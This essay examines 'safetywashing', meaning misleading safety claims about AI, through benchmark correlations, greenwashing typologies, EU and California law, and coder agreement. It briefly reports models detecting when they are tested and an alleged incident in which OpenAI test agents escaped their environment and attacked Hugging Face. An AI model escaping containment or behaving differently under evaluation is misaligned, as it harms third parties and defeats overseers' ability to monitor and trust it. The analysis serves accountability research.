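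The main objection came from a commenter who argued that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, whereas an outsider can measure a company's carbon emissions. The commenter feared that people would use "safety-washing" as a "bludgeon" against anyone whose approach they disliked, including researchers who sincerely put present harms first. Vaintrob agreed that this was a danger, but doubted that the right approach to climate or animal welfare is as well understood as the commenter assumed.

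The objection is convincing against the first tactic on the list, because calling an approach merely convenient implies that a better one exists. It is less convincing against the tactic involving the safety team. A company that says its safety team can stop a release is making a claim about its own organisation, and people with opposite views of AI risk could agree that the claim is false.

Another commenter pointed to Fair Trade, the movement for better terms for producers in poorer countries. Large companies' involvement seemed to have weakened its standards and led to many weak certification schemes. The commenter considered this weak evidence for limiting AI companies' say in safety decisions, but thought that excluding them entirely would be counterproductive. AI companies' involvement could affect outside standards of the kind Vaintrob recommended.

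Forum writers later applied the word to governments too, including the organisers of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, whose closing statement contained a single paragraph on safety. By then the word could describe almost any insincere or inadequate show of concern about AI risk.

### Safetywashing in benchmark results

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave the word a narrower meaning and tried to measure the problem in benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing AI models. If every larger model scores better on a "safety" benchmark, a developer that trains a larger model and reports its higher score as progress in safety may have measured only that the model is more capable.

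To test this, Ren and colleagues needed a single number for each model's general ability. They worked out this number, and its relation to safety scores, in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put each benchmark on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the twelve scores that varied most from model to model. Each model's value on this combination was its capability score.
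3. They oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on it matched their ranking by capability.

The combination in the second step gave each chat model a single score, which accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the models. The highest score listed is 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, and the lowest is −7.56, for a small Qwen model. The scores show only how a model compares with the others in the study.

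Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation for the third step. It is 100 per cent if two rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. If five models rank in the same order for capability and safety, except that the top two swap places, the correlation is 90 per cent. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

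| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Judging everyday moral questions | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answering in ways people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Use in experiments on supervising very capable AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating social groups fairly in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
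| Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP Biosecurity | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose strongly with capability. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models did worse. WMDP Biosecurity has a strong negative correlation with capability, so a larger model would usually score worse on it, and a developer could not use the benchmark to pass that model off as safer.

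A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend as much on its design as on its topic. BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, has two versions. In the first, the text is too ambiguous to settle the question, and in the second, it contains the answer. Scores on the first version had a correlation of −37.3 per cent with capability. The correlation for the second was 76.8 per cent, probably because that version mostly tests reading. The BBQ paper presented the second version only as a comparison for the first, but Google DeepMind reported the second as a safety measure.

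The same problem arises with calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is 70 per cent sure of every answer and gets 70 per cent right, while another is 95 per cent sure and gets 95 per cent right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, also improves as accuracy rises. For models like these, it equals the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. The second model therefore looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

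Among chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure that isolates calibration error. A researcher could choose the Brier score because it is familiar and, without meaning to mislead anyone, report a gain in accuracy as a gain in safety.

Ren and colleagues write that people can exploit the unclear meaning of "AI safety" "intentionally or not". They describe three ways this happens. Companies report convenient measures to improve their public image, researchers present ordinary work as safety research to attract grants, and others assume that anything from a well-known safety team must be about safety. Safetywashing in this sense concerns how people interpret a research result, and it can occur even when the scores are accurate and nobody intends to deceive.

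The study does not use a list of greenwashing types, but its main criticism resembles TerraChoice's sin of irrelevance. If every model of a certain size does well on TruthfulQA, a high score does not help a customer find the safer one, just as a "CFC-free" label does not help a shopper choose between products that are all free of CFCs. A developer that reported a model's improved truthfulness but not its greater knowledge of weapons would also commit TerraChoice's sin of the hidden trade-off.

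A safety gain is still a gain if it comes from greater capability, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users whatever the reason. This justifies the claim "our new model is more truthful", but not "our safety research made the model more truthful" if the improvement came only from making the model larger. Similarly, an airline could be right that it uses less fuel per passenger than it did ten years ago, but wrong to credit its climate programme if the saving came from the newer aircraft that every airline was buying.

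### Replies and later evidence

Readers questioned the method when the team published a summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work. A correlation could therefore result from developers' real safety efforts, and it could change with the choice of models. For example, the negative correlation for WMDP could become positive if developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their most capable models.

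One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depended on the choice of models and did not show causation, but defended them as a practical first step in finding out which problems larger models would not solve by themselves. The researcher also suggested that the method made most sense for models trained in similar ways.

Another reader noted that even a benchmark that correlates highly with capability is of little use for safetywashing if scores barely vary between models. If the most capable model scores 81 and the least capable 80, the ranking may follow capability perfectly, but nobody could advertise the difference as a great advance. The researcher conceded that the team had not thought closely about this, and that it would have been more natural to consider how much the scores varied.

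*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Some of the tests may be poor, or their designers may have had different but reasonable ideas of a property such as bias. In either case, a good score on one test is weak evidence of how the model would do on another test meant to measure the same property.

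They also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning than with other measures of bias. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report in recent releases. Two years after Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for using the easier version of BBQ, the practice was evidently still common.

This complicates Ren and colleagues' advice to design safety benchmarks whose scores do not correlate with capability, because a test that produced random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Desai and colleagues' results show why a developer would also need evidence that the test agrees with other tests of the same property.

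The correlations can change as more models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Models' success at recognising the safe records correlated 85 per cent with general knowledge among the first nine models, but 16 per cent among 20. Under the 40 per cent rule, this measure would have counted as following capability among the nine models and as separate from it among the 20. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their figures are probably steadier than those for nine, but a value near the threshold could still cross it.

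A more basic fault of R-Judge's main score is that a program could beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested by answering "unsafe" every time, without assessing the records. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right and the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, the program would get 0.527 on the first and 1 on the second, for a combined score of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69.

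*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to check how far chance could explain differences in results. The 2024 correlations are best read as a description of models from that period. They still give anyone reason to ask a developer today whether a safety score improved more than one would expect from the model's general ability.

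### AI washing

"AI washing" usually refers to exaggerated claims about using AI at all. Fortune (2026) gives the example of the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose 600 per cent after it vaguely announced in April 2026 that it would turn to AI. The article defines AI washing as overselling AI's benefits while glossing over its risks, so the definition covers safety only as something companies leave out.

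Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, offers a full typology, with a greenwashing counterpart for each type.

| Type | AI example | Greenwashing counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious AI claims | Calling a workflow with fixed rules "AI-powered" | "100% eco-friendly" with no certification |
| Overstated autonomy or capability | Advertising a service that relies on human staff as fully autonomous | Calling a hybrid car "zero-emissions" |
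| Vague or misleading terminology | "Smart" or "deep learning" with no technical detail | "Green" or "natural" with no criteria |
| Symbolic implementation | Attaching a simple model that does not change the results | A small "recycled" label on a product whose manufacture still pollutes |
| Omitted limitations | Not disclosing bias from training data, or that people review the outputs | Not disclosing emissions earlier in the supply chain |
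| Ethics or trust washing | Publishing an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it | Publishing sustainability pledges while practices stay the same |

Some of the AI examples match their greenwashing counterparts only loosely. Calling a product that runs on fixed rules "AI-powered" is a false claim, whereas calling a product "100% eco-friendly" without certification is a vague and unsupported one. TerraChoice would classify the two under different sins.

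Only the last two types concern safety directly. A developer that conceals a known failure, or publishes a responsible-AI policy that nobody enforces, misleads people about the risk. The first four concern whether a product contains AI and how good that AI is. Overstating a medical system's accuracy could endanger patients, but the claim is still about performance.

Exaggerating a frontier model's capabilities can make it sound less safe, because a model that is very good at finding security holes is also a better tool for attackers. A developer that wanted such a model to look safer would have a reason to understate what it can do. Elsayed's typology has no clear category for this. The closest is an omitted limitation, but here the developer would be omitting an ability.

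*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) does include understatement, although about the use of AI. It distinguishes "deceptive boasting", when a company falsely claims to use AI, from "deceptive denial", when a company uses AI but says it does not. In its experiment, 401 Americans read about a fictional health insurer whose cover turned out to be worse than they had hoped. The versions differed in whether the insurer said it used AI and whether it did.

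People judged the insurer more harshly for falsely denying that it used AI than for truthfully saying that it did not. They did not judge it more harshly for falsely claiming to use AI than for truthfully claiming to. The researchers attribute the harsher judgement to a sense of betrayal. People may care particularly about hidden AI when an insurer has let them down, so the result might not extend to other products, and is even less likely to extend to developers that play down a dangerous ability. Still, it is a reason for a typology of AI claims to record whether a misleading statement exaggerates a company's AI or plays it down.

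### The Safety Washing Index

*Safety Washing*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the most recent attempt and the one that focuses least on what companies say. It compares its title term to greenwashing but defines it as the systematic overestimation of a language model's safety by current evaluation methods. Under this definition, safety washing could occur even when a developer runs a test honestly and reports the results accurately.

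The framework separates "structural decoupling" from ordinary distribution shift, in which a model is used in situations that differ from those in its tests. For instance, a model that passed a test in English might fail in Polish, and adding Polish questions would reveal the problem. Structural decoupling presumably refers to a more lasting gap between scores and behaviour, which new questions would not necessarily close. Such a gap can arise when a model detects that it is being tested.

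The framework combines five mechanisms of safety washing, which its abstract does not list, into a Safety Washing Index. The index is an audit rubric with several criteria and four formal design requirements. It is meant to help with outside audits, system card disclosures and regulatory standards.

The case for the framework rests on existing studies cited as evidence for each of the five mechanisms. These studies can show that the problems are real, but not that the index measures them well. To test the index, auditors would have to apply it to several models and check whether those with worse ratings behaved less safely in use than their benchmark scores had suggested. No such test seems to have been published, so a rating on the index is not yet good evidence that one developer's results are more trustworthy than another's.

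### What each attempt kept and changed

None of these attempts uses all of an earlier typology. The table compares them with TerraChoice's sins and with two distinctions, firm versus product and statement versus presentation. Some of the matches are matters of interpretation because the categories do not always have the same names.

| Attempt | What it classifies | Categories kept | Categories dropped | What it added |
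|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinewashing | Companies' communication and conduct on AI ethics | Vagueness, fibbing, false labels, misleading images, firm and product levels; hidden trade-offs and irrelevance as forms of omission | Lesser of two evils | Misleading by means of the AI itself |
| Safetywashing on the forums | Companies, research projects and, later, governments | Firm and product levels, vagueness, decoupling | Most of the seven sins, misleading images | Dismissing safety concerns as a tactic |
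| Safetywashing in benchmark results | Interpretations of test scores | Irrelevance and hidden trade-offs, though not by name | Firm-level conduct as a category, false labels, misleading images | A measured correlation with capability |
| AI washing in Elsayed's typology | Claims about using AI, and how well | Fibbing, vagueness, omission, decoupling | Irrelevance, lesser of two evils, misleading images | Overstated autonomy |
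| Safety Washing Index | Methods of evaluating models | Decoupling, between test results and behaviour in use | The need for a misleading statement by a company | An audit rubric |

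## Which categories the law enforces

TerraChoice had no power to make a company withdraw a vague claim. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which has applied since 27 September 2026, added several kinds of misleading environmental claim to an existing list of practices that EU law treats as unfair in all circumstances. National authorities can act against a listed practice without showing that it would mislead shoppers. Authorities and courts judge other practices case by case.

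### The European bans

The table gives the new bans on environmental claims and the closest sin for each.

| What the directive bans | Example | Closest sin |
|---|---|---|
| A generic environmental claim, unless the seller can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to it | "Climate-friendly packaging" with no explanation | Vagueness |
| A sustainability label with no certification scheme or public authority behind it | A seal that a company designed and awarded to itself | False labels |
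| A claim about a whole product or business that is true of only one part | "Made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled | Hidden trade-off |
| Presenting something the law requires of every product in a category as a distinctive feature | Advertising the absence of a chemical that no competitor may use | Irrelevance |
| A claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive climate impact because of carbon offsets | "Climate neutral", because the seller paid for tree planting | None |

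The ban on generic claims is the closest match to vagueness, and it is stricter than TerraChoice's test. A seller can avoid the ban by explaining the claim clearly and prominently in the same place, so an explanation on a website doesn't count for a claim on a package. The seller can also avoid it by showing excellent performance through the EU Ecolabel, an officially recognised national ecolabel or a top rating under another EU law. This evidence has to cover the whole claim. An energy rating of A can support "energy efficient", but no environmental rating is enough for "responsible", because that word also refers to how a company treats people.

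The ban on labels is broader than TerraChoice's sin, which covered only labels that gave a false impression of outside endorsement. The ban applies even if the company says the seal is its own. SC Johnson's Greenlist label, which Makower thought TerraChoice had treated unfairly, would probably be illegal on a product sold in Europe today, even if the programme behind it was good.

The ban on whole-product claims is much narrower than the hidden trade-off category. A seller who labels a roll of paper towels "60% recycled fibre" complies with the ban if the figure is right for the whole roll, even if the mill pollutes a river. The authority has to determine which part of the product the claim describes, but does not have to decide which environmental effects matter most. The ban also covers claims about whole companies. A company may not imply that it runs entirely on renewable energy if several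 of its sites burn fossil fuels.

TerraChoice's example of "CFC-free" shaving gel fits the ban on advertising legal requirements almost exactly. TerraChoice also objected to advertising benefits that most competitors offered voluntarily, which this ban does not cover. A separate rule lets authorities act case by case against claims of irrelevant benefits, such as gluten-free bottled water.

The remaining three sins have no environmental ban of their own:

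- **No proof.** A specific claim is not banned merely because the seller has not published the evidence. Promises about future environmental performance are treated more strictly. Authorities can find them misleading if the seller has no detailed public plan that an independent expert regularly checks.
- **Lesser of two evils.** A seller of organic cigarettes can still call the tobacco organic if it is.
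- **Fibbing.** The older general rule against misleading practices already covers false claims. The new list adds a few particular falsehoods, such as overstating how many cycles a washing machine will last.

Lawmakers mostly banned the sins that they could turn into factual questions. An authority can find out whether a certification scheme exists, or whether the law already requires a feature, without deciding what an ordinary shopper would believe. None of the bans in the table mentions intent, so an authority can enforce them without accusing anyone of lying. The boundaries of the bans are still untested. The European Commission describes its guidance on the directive as preliminary because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

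Two of these rules apply to any product, and not only to environmental claims. One bans advertising a legal requirement as a distinctive feature, and an older one bans falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. A developer that told European consumers that the UK AI Security Institute had approved its chatbot would break the older rule, since the institute does not approve models. A developer that advertised a compulsory safety framework as a distinctive feature might not break the other rule, because it covers only requirements that apply to every product in the category, and smaller developers may not need a framework.

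In the United States, the FTC's Green Guides explain how the commission applies its general power against deceptive practices to environmental marketing. They advise against unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly" and warn that a true "free of" claim can still deceive. They also tell marketers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, which addresses the sin of no proof more directly than the new European bans do. But the guides are not binding, so to win a case the FTC has to show that the particular claim was deceptive.

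### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53 also relies on a general test of deception. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, contains two prohibitions:

- No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" arising from its models, or about how it manages that risk.
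- A large frontier developer must not make such a statement "about its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

Neither rule covers a statement if the developer made it "in good faith" and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely repeated a false figure without trying to check it might not meet the second condition. The state therefore does not always have to prove an intent to deceive.

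According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added this exception to the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The limit applies to each violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

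The wording clearly covers fibbing. It also covers a false label if, for example, a developer invents an outside review of its model's biological risks. The law does not define "materially", but courts in other fields usually ask whether a statement would matter to a reasonable person's decision. Presenting a compulsory framework as voluntary might mislead readers without meeting that standard. The rule covers only a "statement", so it is unclear whether a misleading chart or logo would count in California. The European definition of an environmental claim expressly includes pictures and symbols.

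A true claim made without evidence does not break the rule on false statements. SB 53 addresses missing evidence separately, by requiring developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

Three invented cases show where the limits lie.

A large developer might make a vague claim by calling a new model "our safest yet" when it is less likely than its predecessor to produce abusive language but more likely to help someone make a weapon. California's Attorney General would have to show that the phrase was about catastrophic risk, and the company could answer that it meant everyday safety. The company could also call the phrase puffery, as BlueTriton did with its claims about water. Vagueness would therefore help the company in California, whereas using "eco-friendly" without explanation is itself an offence under the European directive.

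In one example of a **hidden trade-off**, a developer accurately reports that its model poses little biological risk but does not mention that the model can carry out cyberattacks without help. If the report is clearly about biology, the statement is probably lawful. If the developer writes that it tested the model for catastrophic risk and found little, the statement is misleading, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks.

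A large developer might state in its framework that it will not release a model until outside experts have finished testing it, then release one a week before the testing ends. The promise may have been sincere, so it was not necessarily a false statement. But SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so the early release would violate the law. If the developer then announces that it followed its framework, it may commit a second violation. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so an honest belief that it had complied would not excuse the early release.

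The duty to comply is the clearest legal counterpart to policy-practice decoupling, but the policy is a framework that the company writes itself. The company can also change the framework, and because it has 30 days to publish a change, the change can seemingly take effect before the public learns of it. The duty does not cover promises outside the framework, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power. The law also does not directly address means-ends decoupling, since a company can follow a framework that does little to prevent a catastrophe.

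### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could have become the first test of this law. The group and OpenAI disagree over whether OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for every model with high cyber capability or only for those that also had long-range autonomy.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The company based its view of GPT‑5.3‑Codex's autonomy on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) does not settle how well the model works alone, because it describes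 the model as able to take on "long-running tasks" but also describes a user steering it while it works.

Under SB 53, the dispute raises separate questions about OpenAI's conduct and its statements. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI would have broken its duty to comply, even if it had misread its own rules in good faith. Its statement that it was activating the associated safeguards might still be lawful if its reading was reasonable. If the court accepted both OpenAI's reading and OpenAI's finding about autonomy, neither the conduct nor the statement would be a violation.

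Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought OpenAI was calling the framework's wording ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had not followed its plan. A company should not be able to benefit from writing an unclear rule, but SB 53 gives courts no instructions for interpreting one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own plans and change them.

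The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models it used internally on a large scale. In September, the Midas Project made its second allegation, about the missing risk tiers that Forlini described. None of these reports describes an official finding that OpenAI broke the law.

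### California's suit against OpenAI

California did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different event. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

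OpenAI's safety statements are central to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It calls these assurances "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public", alleging that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

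These assurances describe how OpenAI tests its models, so they are claims about the firm. If the state is right, they are cases of policy-practice decoupling, and the most specific ones may also be fibs. The state is better placed than outside critics to prove this because it can demand internal records, although it complains that OpenAI has so far supplied few useful ones.

The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. Drummond's conflicting figures for spilled coal came to light through a similar comparison. The gap could be innocent if OpenAI used a narrower definition in public or was still investigating some incidents. The public figure would be misleading if readers had reason to take it as the full number.

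OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. This response is relevant to the charge that OpenAI is a continuing danger, but it does not show that its assurances before the attack were accurate.

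The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Because it prohibits "unlawful" practices, the state can use it to bring claims based on violations of other laws. A practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even without proof of intent. The law therefore covers misleading statements about harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

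California's SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, whereas the attackers gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

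The penalties also differ. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would need to prove 400 violations by one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single serious one. It is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Its attorney general accuses the company of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

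As of late November, there were no reports of a court ruling on California's allegations. The complaint contains only California's account, and OpenAI has not yet answered the evidence at trial.

### Why environmental law can name phrases

European lawmakers could ban unsupported "eco-friendly" claims because sellers already had ways to support them. The EU Ecolabel and the energy ratings existed before the ban, with published criteria and outside checks. AI has no equivalent, so if lawmakers banned "safe" unless a developer could show recognised excellent safety performance, they would first have to decide who recognises it. The UK AI Security Institute refuses to certify models, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only how a company manages AI. If lawmakers accepted that certificate as proof, the ban could make "safe" more misleading by giving it official backing.

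Lawmakers also had decades of environmental advertising to learn from. "Green" and "natural" had appeared on thousands of products, and researchers had repeatedly documented their misuse. AI safety claims are newer, and their wording changes with the tests and the models. A list of forbidden phrases could soon be out of date, but a general test of deception can cover new phrases.

However, the difference is partly between Europe and the United States, not only between the environment and AI. The Green Guides show that American law relies on a general test even for environmental claims, where good standards exist. American courts also protect truthful advertising under the First Amendment, which would make a ban on particular words harder to defend. New York and Illinois, like California, have avoided such bans for AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds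 that they have also built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Under a general test, companies cannot be sure in advance which statements are lawful. A cautious company might therefore avoid discussing catastrophic risk, or keep its statements too vague to disprove. SB 53 limits the silence by requiring developers to publish risk assessments, but does little about the vagueness. Lawmakers could reduce vagueness without first defining "safe". For example, they could require any developer that calls a model its safest to name the hazards, tests and earlier models behind the comparison. The European rule similarly lets a seller use a broad phrase if it explains the phrase in the same place.

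## Whether the categories can be applied consistently, and what they leave out

If a law required developers to explain what they mean by "our safest model yet", an official would still have to judge whether an explanation was clear enough. If two officials judged the same explanation differently, the company would not know what it should have written. Researchers check for this problem by measuring intercoder agreement, which is how often people who independently classify the same statements choose the same category.

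### How to measure agreement

A simple percentage can make agreement look better than it is, because two people will sometimes choose the same category by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), which compares how AI models label laboratory tests, gives the standard formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

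A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders each sort the same 50 AI safety statements into four categories. Each chooses vagueness 20 times, no proof 15 times, hidden trade-off 10 times and acceptable 5 times. They choose the same category for 30 of the 50 statements, so their observed agreement is 0.60.

If they had assigned the same labels at random, the probability that both chose vagueness for a given statement would have been 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The other three categories add 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.30, or 15 of the 50 statements.

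kappa = (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43

The coders therefore achieved a little under half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) sets out a scale from 1977, which many researchers still use, where values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate". Researchers usually want more than 0.67 before they draw conclusions from the labels. These cut-offs are conventions, but a team that got 0.43 would do well to rewrite its definitions before publishing how common each sin is.

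Kappa is especially useful when a category is rare. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two AI models coded about 62,000 chatbot answers for a fault that appeared in roughly 5 per cent of them. They agreed on 97 per cent of the answers, but kappa was only 0.60, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 92 per cent agreement.

Fibbing could cause the same difficulty. If two coders each found two fibs among 100 statements, with no overlap, they would agree on 96 statements, but their kappa would be slightly below zero.

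Kappa measures agreement, so a high value doesn't show that the labels are right. In the study of laboratory tests, every pair of the seven AI models had a kappa above 0.9 on one task, but models can all make the same mistake, as can people who have learned the same bad rule.

### Agreement in greenwashing research

Many studies report how much greenwashing they found, but this does not show whether other coders would have found the same. *It's not easy being green…Or is it?* (Baum, 2010) examined 247 American and British advertisements and found some greenwashing in 75 per cent of them. A second coder could also arrive at 75 per cent but identify different advertisements. The results of the 1993 matrix are also judgements, since Carlson and colleagues reported which claims were most likely to be "considered" misleading.

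Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Greenwashing*, reviewed 61 studies that used software to analyse climate communication, and complained that many did not report how well the people who labelled the training examples agreed. Some did, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does and can be read in much the same way.

| What the coders had to decide | Material | Alpha |
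|---|---|---|
| Whether a text makes a green claim | Marketing tweets | 0.82 |
| Whether a text makes a green claim | Paragraphs from company reports | 0.47 |
| Whether a paragraph is specific | Paragraphs from company reports | 0.17 |

Tweets may be easier to code because each one is short and makes sense by itself, whereas a paragraph in a report often depends on the pages around it. System cards and safety frameworks are more like company reports than tweets, so they will probably be harder to code.

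The 0.17 is the most worrying figure for anyone who wants to use TerraChoice's list, because deciding whether a text is specific is close to deciding whether it is vague. The coders' definition required "clear, tangible, and firm-specific details" about goals, actions and the like. A paragraph can give a date and a factory but leave the goal unclear, and two careful people could easily disagree about which matters more. Coders might do better judging single sentences with a narrower question.

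Coders who disagree often discuss the case until they agree, and TerraChoice's project lead settled disagreements in a similar way in 2010. This produces a single set of labels but can hide how much judgement went into them. Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger reviewed 111 studies in *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing* and warned that other researchers may find scores that rely on such judgement hard to reproduce. One of the studies scored companies from 1 to 5 on missing evidence, vagueness, false labels, hidden trade-offs and irrelevance. Its researchers chose how much each fault counted and which average score made a company a greenwasher.

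One remedy is to replace a broad category with several yes-or-no questions. The Climate Social Science Network's *Greenwashing Assessment Framework* does this for vagueness. One of its questions is whether a claim fails to specify if it covers a whole product, its packaging or only a portion. For AI, the questions could include whether a statement names the hazard, the model version and the test. Two people should agree more easily on the answers than on whether the statement is "vague".

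The greenwashing assessment framework treats a "yes" to any one of its 28 questions as greenwashing, so a company has many chances to fail, just as a product with several claims had many chances to commit one of TerraChoice's sins. Trellis reports that more than 260 studies have cited the framework since 2022, and that two prominent papers using it found rates of greenwashing that many sustainability professionals would consider unrealistically high. *Testing the greenwashing assessment framework* (Hill, Nemes and colleagues, 2025) reports the first empirical test of the framework, three years after it appeared, and proposes a revision. Clear questions can make coders more consistent, but someone still has to decide how many faults, and which ones, justify an accusation of greenwashing.

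### Automated detection

Software can apply one rule to millions of texts. Kubinec and Mahajan (2025), in *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, studied political and social advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They asked three research assistants and six AI models whether each of 1,000 advertisements was greenwashing. The research assistants could spend up to five minutes looking up the background. The models were far more likely than the research assistants to label an advertisement as greenwashing.

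Kubinec and Mahajan then used a statistical model to combine the AI models' answers with other evidence, such as whether an advertisement mentioned carbon capture. This gave each advertisement a score with a range of uncertainty. They could classify only 21.8 per cent of the advertisements with high probability, 3.1 per cent as political greenwashing and 18.7 per cent as free of it. The human coders had put the share of greenwashing at 1.6 per cent.

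The AI models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and today's best models would probably read the advertisements better. They would still need correctly labelled examples to learn from, and Calamai and colleagues found that no dataset of verified greenwashing cases existed. They attribute this to vague definitions, evidence that is often spread over several documents, and the risk of a defamation suit for a researcher who publishes a list of guilty companies. Only nine of the 111 studies that Lublóy and colleagues reviewed used actual incidents. The others measured signs that a company might be greenwashing. *Measuring greenwashing* (Bernini, Giuliani and La Rosa, 2023), an earlier review, also found that real cases were scarce, and that the few studies that calculated a measure relied mainly on people's perceptions.

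Even with real incidents, the number counted as greenwashing depends on the search method. When the European Securities and Markets Authority looked for greenwashing controversies in a commercial database, a search for the word "greenwashing" found 257, while two experts who read the descriptions found 630.

Calamai and colleagues note that a detector can perform well on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases but much worse when only 5 per cent are positive. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 safety statements are misleading, and that a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of the misleading statements and 90 per cent of the sound ones. It would catch 45 misleading statements but also flag 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the statements it flagged would be sound. It could still give a human reviewer a useful shortlist.

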